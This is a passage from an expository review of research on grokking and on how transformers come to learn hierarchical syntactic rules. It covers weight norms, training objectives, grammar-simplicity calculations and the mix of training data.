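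The norm can still affect how long grokking takes. With learning rate $\eta$ and decay strength $\lambda$, weight decay multiplies the weights by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step. If nothing else changed the weights, the squared norm would shrink exponentially, and the time to get from a memorizing solution to a smaller general one would be about

$$\frac{1}{2\eta\lambda}\log\frac{\lVert\theta_{\text{mem}}\rVert^2}{\lVert\theta_{\text{gen}}\rVert^2}.$$

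Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, derive a delay of this form, up to a constant factor.

Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) later tested the weight norm's role in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* by rescaling the weights after every training step to hold the norm fixed. The networks generalized at every norm tested in the main range, but the time they took grew exponentially with the norm. For the simplest networks, raising the norm by a tenth of its usual value at grokking roughly doubled that time. Some networks that seemed unable to generalize had therefore not been trained for long enough. Adding layer normalization, a standard transformer component that rescales vectors to a common size, changed the effect.

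Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, studied where to put normalization in one-layer transformers learning addition modulo 113. The networks generalized fastest with normalization before the feedforward step. With normalization before the attention step alone, they were only slightly faster than with none. All these versions learned the same kind of solution, based on periodic functions, so the placement changed how soon they found it. How fast a network fitted the training data did not predict how soon it would generalize.

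This may be because a feedforward step can use the length of its input vector as a shortcut for memorizing. Singh and colleagues measured a much higher training loss with this length removed, so the network without normalization had been relying on it. They also questioned the idea that a network first fits the data with almost fixed internal features and only later learns useful ones, because the features in their networks changed throughout training. Their main experiments cover only modular addition.

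A design that speeds up generalization on one task may prevent it on another. In *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, Yildirim (2026) forced a transformer's internal vectors to have length 1 and limited the size of its logits. On modular addition, this cut the average time to generalize from about 54,000 passes through the data to about 2,500. On permutations of five objects, where the order in which they are combined matters, ordinary transformers generalized in 8 of 10 runs. The constrained ones fitted the training data perfectly but did not generalize in any run within 100,000 passes.

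### A late change of grammatical rule

In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues asked whether earlier tests of transformers on grammar had stopped training too soon. They trained transformers with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 layers on question formation and tense inflection, using the language-modelling objective. They ran each depth with 10 random seeds, for 300,000 steps per run.

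The table shows average generalization accuracy at the best depth for each task, first at the point where earlier researchers would have stopped and then at the end of training.

| Task | Usual stopping point | After 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Question formation | under 40% | nearly 90% |
| Tense inflection | under 50% | nearly 80% |

Several seeds came close to 100% generalization accuracy. In a third task, the networks had to close nested brackets in patterns that did not occur in training. Generalization accuracy again kept rising after in-distribution accuracy had levelled off. Murty and colleagues called this delayed improvement structural grokking.

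Ahuja and colleagues later found the same delay, but networks trained for as long on most other objectives did not make the shift, so training length was not the only difference from Petty and Frank's experiments. The runs also involved far fewer passes through the data than those in arithmetic. With Ahuja and colleagues' batches of eight examples, 300,000 steps are 24 passes.

Early in training, the networks could already turn new sentences of the familiar types into questions, so "memorization" does not quite fit this stage, although Murty and colleagues describe the shift as one from memorization to generalization. In the networks that Ahuja and colleagues tracked, generalization accuracy was only about 5% after some 9,000 steps, close to the 0% expected from the linear rule. Qin and colleagues therefore separate the two phenomena as follows.

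| | Classic grokking | Structural grokking |
|---|---|---|
| Early behaviour | memorized answers | linear rule |
| Late behaviour | general rule | hierarchical rule |
| In-distribution accuracy | low, then high | near 100% throughout |
| Where the change shows | ordinary test examples | disambiguating examples |

This difference limits how much circuit efficiency can explain about grammar. A memorizing circuit becomes less efficient with each new example, but the linear rule handles any number of ambiguous questions equally efficiently, so adding more of them would not by itself favour the hierarchical rule. The same argument would work only if the hierarchical rule let the model do the whole training task more efficiently, including predicting all the other words.

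### Depth and tree-like computation

To compare depths, Murty and colleagues counted how many of the 10 seeds reached a generalization accuracy above 80% at some point in training. On both tasks, most seeds succeeded at an intermediate depth, while very shallow and very deep networks rarely or never did. Petty and Frank's three-layer transformers may have been too shallow as well as too briefly trained.

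The best depth probably depends on other choices too. Ahuja and colleagues tried depths from 2 to 16 layers with an objective that counts only predictions of the output, and the 12-layer model did best on questions. In arithmetic, *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports a U-shaped pattern, rather than an inverted U, for networks without attention. Four of five seeds generalized with two layers, none with four and three with eight. The eight-layer networks were also wider and had layer normalization and shortcut connections between layers, so depth may not explain why they generalized more often than the four-layer ones.

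Murty and colleagues then looked for a property of the networks that would identify the best depth. They measured the weight norm divided by the number of layers, and also attention sparsity, which is high when each attention head puts most of its weight on a few words. Both measures rose during training at every depth. The shallow networks ended with the largest norms and the sparsest attention, yet never learned the hierarchical rule.

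A third measure, the tree-structuredness score, did identify the best depth on both tasks. It measures how closely a tree network, like those McCoy and colleagues built, could reproduce the transformer's computation on a sentence. The method also finds the binary tree that gives the closest match, and researchers can compare that tree with the correct parse. The team calculated the score every 3,000 steps from 10,000 training sentences, so they needed no disambiguating examples.

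In all the networks, including those that failed the generalization test, the best-matching trees moved towards the correct parses. A transformer can therefore group words correctly and still move the wrong auxiliary, much as the GRUs did when McCoy and colleagues gave them brackets. The networks whose computation stayed closest to a tree generalized best.

This evidence is only a correlation, and the published comparison covers just three depths per task. Nandi and colleagues later strengthened it with an experiment in which making a transformer's vectors more tree-like raised its scores.

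### Does longer training bring the hierarchical rule?

Longer training gives a network more time to change its rule but does not guarantee that it will. Even at the best depth, some of Murty and colleagues' seeds fell short. Ahuja and colleagues' five seeds averaged about 75% on both tasks, with some seeds at 100%. On questions, the ordinary transformers in Nandi and colleagues' comparison trained for longer and did worse.

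A run that has not shifted by step 300,000 might still shift later, as the experiments with fixed weight norms suggest, and no finite run can rule this out. But in Qin and colleagues' experiments, some runs stabilised at 0% and showed no sign of moving towards the hierarchical rule. They trace this to the mix of sentences in the training data, and argue that a network shifts gradually only when parts of the data favour different rules, and otherwise learns one of the rules straight away.

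*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) reports that when networks were trained on arithmetic, the time to grok usually varied little between seeds, with a typical standard deviation of 8% of the mean. But near the limit of the conditions under which networks grok, chance could decide whether a run generalized within its 150,000 steps.

Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, repeated training runs of a transformer with 11,856 weights, changing only the number of processor threads. The thread count affects the order in which the computer adds numbers, which changes the tiny rounding errors. Changing the thread count altered whether the network grokked for 49 of 300 seeds, with no detectable effect on the overall success rate. Several differences between single runs that Ootani had at first taken for real effects disappeared when he compared many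 seeds. Similar caution seems sensible for grammar, where studies of long training often use only five or ten seeds.

### Stopping on validation accuracy

On grammar tasks, in-distribution accuracy can't be used to predict when a network will switch rules, because both rules score 100% on it. Qin and colleagues found that this accuracy was stable over time and almost identical across seeds, even while generalization accuracy differed widely. Researchers who stop training when in-distribution accuracy levels off can therefore learn which rule the network follows at that stage, but they may learn little about which rule it would follow later.

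Stopping when the loss on held-out examples stops falling can end a run long before the network generalizes. In Power and colleagues' experiment on division, this loss rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 before it finally fell. But a suitable architecture can sometimes make very long training unnecessary. DuSell and Cotterell stopped their grammar experiments when the held-out loss stopped falling, and their transformers with stacks still did better on German questions than the transformer that Ahuja and colleagues had trained for much longer.

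A more direct check is to save the network at intervals and test each version on disambiguating examples. This requires knowing which rules are competing and which one is right. If there are enough such examples, it may be better to train on some of them. When Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 disambiguating examples to the 100,000 ambiguous ones, the network reached perfect generalization within a few thousand steps. Without such examples in the training data, generalization accuracy keeps swinging up and down in some runs, so even the last step of a long run is a somewhat arbitrary place to stop.

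## What the model is asked to predict, and which rule is simpler

Petty and Frank, whose transformers learned the linear rule, used the sequence-to-sequence objective and stopped training early. Murty and colleagues used language modelling and trained for much longer. Ahuja and colleagues noticed the difference in objective, which earlier work had not discussed, and tested its effect by training transformers on five objectives for the same length of time.

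### Five objectives, one training length

The table shows what each objective asks for when the example is the 21-token sequence about the walrus and the dogs.

| Objective | Network | What counts towards the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Language modelling | one stack | all 21 tokens |
| Prefix language modelling | one stack | the 10 tokens of the question |
| Sequence-to-sequence | encoder and decoder | the 10 tokens of the question |
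| Cloze completion | one stack | the auxiliary, or "empty", at each place in the question where an auxiliary could stand |
| Classification | one stack | one choice among *do*, *does*, *don't* and *doesn't* |

The team used five tasks: English questions, German questions, passives, tense inflection and a new one called simple agreement. In simple agreement, the network receives the beginning of a present-tense sentence, such as "my zebra by the yaks", and is tested on whether it gives a higher probability to *swims* or *swim*. As in tense inflection, the training sentences fit both agreement rules.

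Each combination of task and objective was run with five seeds for 300,000 training steps, except that simple agreement, which has half as many examples, was run for 200,000. In-distribution accuracy was close to 100% in almost every case. Language modelling was the only objective that gave high generalization accuracy on all five tasks. It averaged 76% on English questions, with some seeds at 100%. The sequence-to-sequence objective did well on tense inflection, and prefix language modelling did well on passives. Apart from these two cases, no seed trained with an objective other than language modelling reached 100% generalization accuracy.

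Short training can't explain these failures, since models were trained for the same number of steps on a given task whatever the objective. For an ordinary transformer learning English questions, the late shift seems to need both long training and the right objective.

The comparison with the sequence-to-sequence objective is imperfect because the network also changes, from a single stack with 18 million weights to an encoder-decoder with 25 million. Prefix language modelling avoids this problem because it uses the same single stack as language modelling, with the same input in the same order. The only difference is that the loss leaves out predictions of the statement.

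Ahuja and colleagues checked whether the other four objectives had failed on English questions because of poorly chosen settings. They varied the number of layers from 2 to 16, the number of attention heads per layer from 2 to 32, and the length of the vectors from 64 to 1,024, changing one setting at a time. None of the four objectives matched language modelling at any setting. Prefix language modelling with 12 layers came closest, averaging 60%, and three of its five seeds generalized perfectly. On German questions and passives, prefix language modelling did as well as language modelling at some depths. Training a transformer to predict the words of the statement therefore helps on English questions, but a transformer can sometimes learn the hierarchical rule without it.

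The objective also matters for recurrent networks. McCoy and colleagues' GRUs without attention scored close to 0% on questions, but all of them were trained on the sequence-to-sequence objective. When Ahuja and colleagues trained two-layer GRUs as language models, the networks learned the hierarchical rule, but GRUs trained on the sequence-to-sequence objective again did not. Part of what looked like an effect of architecture in 2020 may have been due to the objective.

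The good sequence-to-sequence result on tense inflection is probably misleading. In McCoy and colleagues' dataset, the first noun is always the subject of the main verb, so a network that makes the verb agree with the first noun scores 100% without using phrase structure. The team found two signs that the sequence-to-sequence networks used such a shortcut. Their tree-structuredness score, which Murty and colleagues used to compare depths, stayed low throughout training but rose in the language models. The team also trained simple classifiers to identify a word's grammatical category from a network's final vectors. These classifiers were right 50% of the time for the sequence-to-sequence network and 99% for the language model.

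Even under language modelling, generalization depends on the rest of the training data. When the team removed the sentences the network only had to copy, generalization accuracy dropped significantly on English questions but stayed about the same on tense inflection.

### Adding meaning to the task

Yedetore and Kim (2024), in *Semantic Training Signals Promote Hierarchical Syntactic Generalization in Transformers*, changed the network's task in a different way. Besides copying statements and turning them into questions, their networks had to translate statements into logical formulas. "The newts who don't fly do see the yak" becomes

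$$\text{See}(\iota x.\,\text{Newt}(x)\wedge\neg\text{Fly}(x),\ \iota y.\,\text{Yak}(y)),$$

where $\iota$ stands for "the", $\wedge$ for "and" and $\neg$ for "not". The main verb is on the outside of the formula, and the relative clause is inside the description of the newts. The training questions remained ambiguous.

The first experiment used Petty and Frank's small transformers, the sequence-to-sequence objective and early stopping. Over ten runs, the networks began 5% of the withheld questions with the main auxiliary when trained without formulas, and 60% when trained with them.

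Yedetore and Kim then trained larger networks for 300,000 steps on both objectives, with ten runs each. Without formulas, the sequence-to-sequence networks still scored below 50% after 100,000 steps. With formulas, they mostly scored above 75% after 10,000. The language models made the usual late shift without formulas, and their final scores varied widely between seeds. Adding formulas made the shift much earlier and reduced the variation. The sequence-to-sequence objective therefore does not prevent networks from learning the hierarchical rule, provided that the outputs depend on how words group.

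The formulas help only when the network has to relate them to sentences. In one control experiment, the network copied formulas instead of translating sentences into them, and the benefit disappeared. Additional data with nested structure is therefore not enough on its own.

Translation might also help because it resembles forming a question. In "the newts who do fly don't see the yak", *don't* moves to the front of the question, and the $\neg$ that represents it is at the front of the formula. Yedetore and Kim replaced negation with tense and put the symbol for the main verb's tense at the end of the formula. The formulas still helped, although the new sentences were harder for networks trained without formulas, and only four of ten such language models came to prefer the hierarchical rule.

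The researchers also tried replacing the formulas with simpler exercises. Language models that had to bracket the main auxiliary quickly learned the hierarchical rule, with little variation between seeds. Bracketing the main verb didn't help. Writing out the full parse often led to the hierarchical rule, but results varied a lot. The ability to pick out the main auxiliary may therefore be what matters for language models. But it can't be the whole explanation, because sequence-to-sequence networks learned the linear rule with all three exercises, even though the formulas had helped them.

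### Agreement as a cue

If learning the hierarchical rule depends on picking out the main auxiliary, something in the ordinary training data must teach language models to pick it out. Yedetore and Kim suspected that agreement between the subject and the auxiliary was responsible. To test this, they removed all plural nouns and plural auxiliaries, which left only *does* and *doesn't*, and trained ten language models without formulas. The training questions still fitted both rules. From step 50,000 onwards, eight of the ten models followed the linear rule on every withheld question. The other two ended at 43% and 67%. Networks trained with formulas still learned the hierarchical rule when agreement was removed.

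This result suggests that the objective may matter because it affects how much a network benefits from learning agreement. In "my walrus by the yaks does read", a language model has to predict *does* from the words before it. It can lower its loss by learning that the auxiliary agrees with *walrus* and not with *yaks*, which requires some knowledge of which noun is the subject. A sequence-to-sequence network receives the whole statement, including *does*, and can copy the word into its output, so learning why the auxiliary is singular would do little to lower its loss.

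This can't be a strict requirement, because three of five 12-layer prefix language models learned the hierarchical rule perfectly, even though they too can copy the auxiliary from the statement.

### Why the longer rule could be simpler overall

Ahuja and colleagues propose a more general explanation. A language model has to predict the whole statement as well as the question, including where a relative clause ends and which form of the verb comes next. If it needs to represent phrases for those predictions anyway, it can also use them to form questions with little added complexity. The hierarchical rule, "move the main clause's auxiliary", may then belong to the simplest account of all the words, even though "move the first auxiliary" looks simpler for the question alone.

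The minimum description length principle makes this idea precise. If a predictor gives a piece of data the probability $p$, a computer can use it to store the data in about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so a low language-modelling loss means that the data compress well. Storing the predictor also takes bits, and a more complicated predictor takes more. The best explanation is the predictor that gives the smallest total number of bits for itself and the data together.

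Bayesian inference expresses the same trade-off in probabilities. For a grammar $G$ and training data $D$,

$$\log p(G\mid D)=\log p(G)+\log p(D\mid G)+\text{constant}.$$

The prior $p(G)$ is higher for simpler grammars, and the likelihood $p(D\mid G)$ is higher for grammars that fit the data more closely. The posterior $p(G\mid D)$ is proportional to their product. The normalizing constant $p(D)$ is the same for every grammar, so it doesn't affect which grammar has the highest posterior.

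Ahuja and colleagues took their method from Amy Perfors, Joshua Tenenbaum and Terry Regier, who used it in 2011 to argue that speech to children favours a hierarchical grammar. Ahuja's team applied it to simple agreement, where each example is a single sentence. The grammars generate sentence types, such as "determiner, singular noun, intransitive verb", rather than individual sentences.

The team wrote a context-free grammar for the hierarchical rule and a regular grammar for the linear rule. In a context-free grammar, one symbol can expand into two phrases. A regular grammar produces a sentence from left to right, one category at a time, so its current symbol has to record everything that affects what may come next. A main verb must follow a relative clause on the subject, but the sentence can end after the same clause on the object. A regular grammar therefore needs separate rules for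 the two cases, whereas a context-free grammar can define the relative clause once and use it in both places.

This difference shows in the size of the grammars. With relative clauses, each grammar generates 180 sentence types. The context-free grammar has 38 rules and 25 symbols for phrases, while the regular one has 63 rules and 41 symbols for intermediate states. Without relative clauses, each grammar generates 18 types and the two are almost the same size, with 21 rules and 15 symbols for the context-free grammar and 22 and 14 for the regular one.

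The prior gives lower probability to grammars with more symbols and rules. A grammar with $n$ symbols receives a factor of $2^{-n}$, so the 16 extra symbols in the larger regular grammar lower its log-prior by $16\log 2$, or about 11. Its 25 extra rules, and the choices needed to specify each rule, lower the log-prior much further.

### The result for 120 and 12 sentence types

The training data contain only the sentence types that both grammars can generate, 120 of the 180 types in the larger case and 12 of the 18 in the smaller one. The team also included two extreme grammars, a flat grammar that lists the training types and a one-state grammar that allows any category to follow any other. The logarithms are natural, and a score closer to zero is better.

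| Data and score | Context-free | Regular | Flat | One-state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 types, log-prior | −367 | −619 | −4567 | −58 |
| 120 types, log-likelihood | −639 | −616 | −574 | −2297 |
| 120 types, log-posterior | −1006 | −1235 | −5141 | −2355 |
| 12 types, log-prior | −169 | −190 | −281 | −51 |
| 12 types, log-likelihood | −34 | −30 | −30 | −121 |
| 12 types, log-posterior | −203 | −220 | −311 | −172 |

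The flat grammar fits 120 types as well as any grammar can. It gives each type a probability of 1/120, so its log-likelihood is $120\log(1/120)$, or −574. The context-free and regular grammars fit less closely because they also give some probability to types that never occur in training. But the flat grammar has a large complexity penalty because it has to list every type. The one-state grammar is very simple but fits badly.

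For 120 types, the context-free grammar has the highest posterior. Its log posterior is 229 higher than the regular grammar's, because it gains 252 from being simpler and loses only 23 from fitting the data less well. Encoding the grammar and the data together takes about 1,451 bits with the context-free grammar and 1,782 with the regular grammar.

With 12 types, reusable phrases help less. The context-free grammar still beats the regular one by 17, but the one-state grammar beats both, so an ideal learner with this prior would adopt neither agreement rule.

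Ahuja and colleagues then trained transformers on 50,000 sentences made from each set of types. With 120 types, the networks chose the main verb that agreed with its subject nearly 100% of the time on disambiguating sentences. Always making verbs agree with the first noun would give the same score, so the team also checked every verb in each sentence. The networks got all the verbs right in substantially more than the 33% of sentences where this shortcut would. With 12 types, they chose the correct main verb about 50% of the time, which shows no preference for either rule.

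The team summarizes the smaller dataset as a case where regular grammars have a higher posterior than hierarchical ones. This is true in a limited sense, because the one-state grammar is a special kind of regular grammar. But that grammar contains no agreement rule, and the regular grammar written for the linear rule ranks third.

The team then used a search procedure that merges a grammar's symbols whenever this raises the posterior. On the 12 types, the merged regular grammar scored −159, better than the one-state grammar and the original context-free grammar. The merged context-free grammar scored slightly higher, at −155, but it no longer followed the hierarchical rule, because it also generated sentences in which the verb agreed with the most recent noun. After merging, none of the best candidates strictly followed the hierarchical rule.

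### How much depends on the choice of grammars

Researchers wrote these grammars by hand, and a clumsy grammar can make its rule look more complicated than it is. Merging suggests that this happened to the larger regular grammar. On the 120 types, merging raised its log-prior from −619 to −393, while the context-free grammar's rose only from −367 to −345. The context-free grammar still had the higher log-posterior, −984 against −1051, but its lead shrank from 229 to 67, and its advantage in simplicity fell from 252 to 48. The search takes the best single merge at each step, so it may have missed better grammars of either kind.

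The team also varied the prior's penalty for additional symbols and rules over a wide range, and the main comparisons came out the same. They did not vary how many times each sentence type counts as evidence, although this choice matters a great deal. Their calculation counts each type once, to compare sentence structures without the influence of word frequencies, but the transformer trained on 50,000 sentences, or about 417 for each of the 120 types.

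If each type counted $n$ times, the hand-written context-free grammar's lead over the regular one would be $252-23n$, so the regular grammar would overtake it at $n=11$. From $n=65$, even the flat grammar would beat the context-free one, so an ideal learner that counted every sentence would memorize the list. With 12 types, counting each type twice would make the context-free grammar beat the one-state grammar. The calculation would then favour the hierarchical rule in a case where the transformers showed no preference. The agreement between calculation and experiment therefore depends on how many times each type is counted.

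The evidence also comes from only two datasets. They differ in how varied their sentences are, and variety could affect a network for reasons unrelated to the simplicity of grammars. Ahuja and colleagues describe their result as a correlation and don't claim that the transformer contains either grammar. The match between grammar and transformer is especially loose in the smaller dataset, where the winning grammar allows a verb to follow a verb, but the team only tested which of two agreement rules the transformer preferred.

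Depth complicates that match further. On the 12 types, two-layer transformers followed the linear rule almost completely, while those with more than four layers showed no preference. A calculation about an ideal learner can't explain this difference. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) separates two reasons why a trained transformer may fall short of an ideal Bayesian predictor: it may lack the capacity to represent the solution, or training may not find it. In one experiment, an eight-layer transformer matched the ideal predictor, but a two-layer one did not.

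The calculation also leaves out question formation, where the effect of the objective is clearest. DuSell and Cotterell point out that statement-question pairs are a harder kind of sequence, because the question largely repeats the statement. If sentences could nest without limit, no context-free grammar could generate exactly these pairs. A fair comparison would need other kinds of grammar and would also have to show that the hierarchical rule loses its advantage when only the question counts.

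Yedetore and Kim's experiment without plurals is also hard to reconcile with the general explanation. Much of the context-free grammar's advantage comes from reusing phrases, and removing plurals leaves the relative clauses and prepositional phrases in place, so under that explanation the preference for phrase structure should have survived. Eight of the ten networks lost it completely, which suggests that agreement matters more than the grammar's overall simplicity. The two ideas could still be compatible if transformers can predict most of the other words well enough without representing whole phrases.

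### Trading fit against simplicity outside grammar

Experiments on other tasks give better evidence that transformers balance fit against simplicity. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) studies sequences in which each symbol depends on the previous $s$ symbols. A rule that uses the previous two symbols can make the same predictions as one that uses only the last, so a sequence produced by the simpler rule fits both. In a Bayesian analysis, the penalty for complexity grows in proportion to $V^s$, where $V$ is the number of different symbols. With ten symbols, the penalty is ten times as large for the rule that uses two previous symbols as for the rule that uses one. A transformer that approximates Bayesian inference will therefore choose the simpler rule when both fit the sequence.

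In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) measured how much weight transformers give to the evidence. In one of their three tasks, each training sequence consists of balls drawn from one of $D$ urns, and the network predicts the next ball. A memorizing strategy identifies which urn the balls are coming from. A generalizing strategy estimates the mix of colours from the balls drawn so far, so it also works for a new urn. Memorizing gives better predictions on the training urns, but the network has to store all of them.

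The team modelled the choice between the two strategies as

$$\log\frac{p(M)}{p(G)}=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}(L_G-L_M)-\log 2\,\bigl(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta}\bigr),$$

where $M$ is the memorizing strategy and $G$ the generalizing one, $N$ is the number of training steps, $L$ is a strategy's average loss on the training data and $K$ is its complexity. The first term measures the advantage in fit, and the second the penalty for complexity. Evidence accumulates more slowly than the number of steps. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, for example, four times as much training would only double the first term.

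Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the three constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to networks from 11 training runs. The formula then predicted how closely the networks followed each strategy, with correlations of 0.98 or 0.99 on all three tasks. Networks often began with the simpler, generalizing strategy and later switched to memorizing, as the evidence for it built up. More urns delayed the switch. Networks with wider feedforward layers memorized more readily, as if the penalty on complexity were smaller for them.

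This formula raises a puzzle when applied to the grammars. In the calculation for 120 types, the hand-written context-free grammar, which is hierarchical, is simpler than the regular one, which is linear, but fits slightly worse. A network that moved from the simpler grammar to the one that fits better would therefore learn the hierarchical rule first and end with the linear rule. Transformers instead start with the linear rule and end with the hierarchical one. Ahuja and colleagues say they can't explain why the hierarchical rule comes late. It may be simpler overall but slower to learn, as in Varma and colleagues' account of grokking, or the linear rule may be simpler for a transformer.

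### Simplicity depends on how rules are written

To decide between these possibilities, we would need to know how complex each rule is for a transformer. A common theoretical measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that carries out a rule. No algorithm can compute it in general, so Wurgaft and colleagues ran several file-compression programs on the code and data for each strategy and used the smallest result. They describe the assumed link between this measure and complexity for a transformer as a crucial limitation of their work. The length of a program may not reflect how hard it is to implement with attention heads.

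*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) also models training as a changing trade-off between loss and complexity, and notes that there is no established measure of complexity for deep networks in general. It measures the complexity of trained transformers using a quantity from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that applies to neural networks. This avoids translating rules into a programming language, but it requires a network that has already learned the solution, so it can't be used to predict from a rule alone whether a network will learn it.

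The grammar calculation also gives the same answer for any learner trained on the same sentences, because its prior counts symbols and rules in a notation that linguists and computer scientists chose. Yet DuSell and Cotterell changed which complete questions a transformer preferred by replacing one attention step with a nondeterministic stack, keeping the data, objective and approximate number of weights the same. They also note that for any training set, someone could build a learner that ignores any hints in the data.

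## How the mix of data and chance decide

Transformers trained as language models respond strongly to hints in their training data. Some of the most important hints for forming questions come from statements that the transformers only have to copy. Qin and colleagues showed this by changing those statements while keeping the architecture, objective and length of training the same.

### Sentences the network only copies

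The statements differ in where their relative clauses appear. In a right-branching sentence such as "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait", the relative clause comes at the end. In a centre-embedded sentence such as "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", it separates the subject from its verb. Centre-embedded sentences appear only among the copies, not among the training questions.

The training sets all contained the same questions, and the team trained models with 50 random seeds on each set. In-distribution accuracy was always 100%, but generalization accuracy depended heavily on the copies.

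| Statements to copy | Result on the withheld questions |
|---|---|
| None | no seed learned the hierarchical rule |
| Right-branching only | about 25%, which fits neither rule |
| 99% right-branching, 1% centre-embedded | 0%, the linear rule |
| 10% right-branching, 90% centre-embedded | stable runs split between 0% and 100% |
| Centre-embedded only | most seeds learned the hierarchical rule |

A network choosing at random among *do*, *does*, *don't* and *doesn't* would score 25%. Qin and colleagues describe networks trained without centre embeddings as falling back on shortcuts, but this score suggests that the networks followed no rule consistently. Their training data had no relative clauses on subjects, so the test sentences were probably too unfamiliar. When just 500 of the 50,000 copies were centre-embedded, the networks became consistent but followed the linear rule. They followed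 the hierarchical rule only when the share was much larger.

The copies never include the disputed question, but a language model also has to predict the statements. In a right-branching statement, the main auxiliary usually comes soon after its subject, so the last word or two are enough to predict its form. In "my walrus who the yaks do see does move", a clause separates *walrus* from *does*. Such clauses vary in length and contain a verb of their own, so the network has to track two subject-verb pairs. Qin and colleagues argue that a tree represents these pairs more efficiently than a list of common word sequences. A network that already represents statements this way can use the same structure to find the main auxiliary when it forms a question.

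This explanation seems to depend on agreement. In Yedetore and Kim's experiment without plurals, the copied statements still contained centre embeddings, but most networks learned the linear rule. Centre embeddings may therefore help mainly by making agreement harder to predict from nearby words.

Qin and colleagues also compared two kinds of centre embedding. In "The keys that unlock the cabinet are on the table", both verbs have the same subject, *keys*. In "The keys that the bear uses are on the table", each verb has its own subject, and one subject-verb pair is nested inside the other. Both kinds taught phrase structure equally well for questions, and the first kind taught it better for tense inflection, though one might expect the nested pairs to work better.

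These results also change which evidence matters in the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Pullum and Scholz asked how often children hear sentences that distinguish the two question rules. The linguist David Lightfoot argued in 1989 that a child can learn a rule from simple examples of it if the other sentences the child hears are rich enough. Similarly, the transformers practised only simple questions and learned the relevant structure from more complex statements.

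### Centre embeddings in tense inflection

In tense inflection, centre embeddings can appear in the training examples that change tense as well as in the copied sentences. One such example is "The keys that unlock the cabinets are here", where both nouns are plural. This explains why removing the copied sentences hurt Ahuja and colleagues' networks on questions but not on tense inflection.

Qin and colleagues therefore left out copying and varied the share of centre-embedded sentences from 5% to 95%, keeping the total number of examples fixed. They tested the networks on centre-embedded disambiguating sentences, such as "The keys that unlock the cabinet are here", and on ones with a prepositional phrase after the subject, such as "The keys to the cabinet are here", which the team counts as right-branching.

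With 5% centre embeddings, networks from most seeds scored below chance on right-branching sentences, which suggests they had learned the linear rule, and around chance on centre-embedded ones. As the share rose to 50%, networks from most seeds succeeded on both. Accuracy on right-branching sentences rose even though the training data contained fewer of them, so the centre embeddings had changed the rule that the networks applied to right-branching sentences.

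### Runs that settle and runs that swing

Even with helpful data, some seeds do not learn the hierarchical rule. To find out what happens in these runs, Qin and colleagues measured generalization accuracy every 2,000 steps and calculated its total variation, the average size of the change from one measurement to the next:

$$\text{TV}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\lvert A_t-A_{t-1}\rvert.$$

Here $A_t$ is the accuracy at measurement $t$ and $|T|$ is the number of measurements, about 150 for a run of 300,000 steps. A run that climbs once from 0% to 100% and stays there has a total variation of 100/150, or about 0.7 percentage points, whether the climb is sudden or gradual. A run that swings between 20% and 80% at every measurement has a total variation of 60 points. Total variation is therefore high for runs that keep going back and forth, and a single late shift hardly affects it.

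The team calculated it for five mixtures of right-branching and centre-embedded copies. In every mixture, the stable runs ended near 0% or 100%, while unstable runs could end anywhere in between. An intermediate score in these experiments therefore usually came from a network whose behaviour was still changing. Some runs kept swinging even when the team made the weight updates smaller towards the end of training.

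When nearly all the copies were of one kind, most runs settled on the rule that kind favours. More balanced mixtures produced more unstable runs, and the stable ones could end with either rule. The results for tense inflection were similar.

### How many kinds of sentence

Datasets with the same number of centre embeddings can still differ in variety. Qin and colleagues measured variety by counting distinct syntax trees. "My unicorn loves her rabbit" and "Your zebra eats some apples" count as one tree because only the words differ. The team kept all the copies centre-embedded and changed the number of trees among them. They counted a run as committed to a rule if its final generalization accuracy was above 95% or below 5%.

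| Distinct trees among the copies | Training | What the networks learned |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | stable | behaviour tied to familiar trees |
| 5 to 20 | unstable | different behaviour from seed to seed |
| At least 50 | stable | the hierarchical rule |

In the first case, which the team calls memorization, the networks memorized kinds of sentence rather than individual sentences. The researchers trained networks on data in which all the statements to copy had the same syntax tree, then sorted the test questions by how many changes separated their trees from that one. The networks applied the hierarchical rule to questions with the familiar tree or a similar one. On very different trees, they scored about 25%, the level of random choice. Since the familiar tree had appeared only in statements to copy, the networks could generalize from statements to questions with that tree, but not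 to very different trees. With five trees in training, accuracy no longer depended on how similar a test question's tree was to the trees in training.

The same three stages appeared when the data favoured the linear rule. Here, 99% of the copies were right-branching, and the team varied the number of different trees in the remaining 1%. With few trees the networks memorized, with more they became unstable, and with many they settled on the linear rule. Variety therefore affects whether a network adopts any general rule, and the share of centre embeddings affects which one.

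### A competition between parts of the data

Qin and colleagues use these results to explain structural grokking. The original training data contain both right-branching and centre-embedded statements. In every run on these data, accuracy on the withheld questions fell to 0% around the time training loss levelled off. Accuracy began to rise only later, often with large swings. They argue that the right-branching statements favour the linear rule, that the centre-embedded statements favour the hierarchical rule, and that this competition makes a late shift possible.

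They suggest that classic grokking similarly involves competition between memorized answers and a general rule. A network can easily memorize a dataset with little variety, while a highly varied one pushes it to generalize, so delayed generalization should occur somewhere in between. Power and colleagues' arithmetic experiments partly fit this, since the delay disappeared when the network trained on much more of the arithmetic table.

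Competition would explain why the shift is slow and unreliable, but not why the linear rule comes first. This explanation is also hard to test fully with questions. The training questions are always right-branching, so even when all the copies are centre-embedded, half of the training data still fits the simpler pattern.

### Indirect evidence in ordinary text

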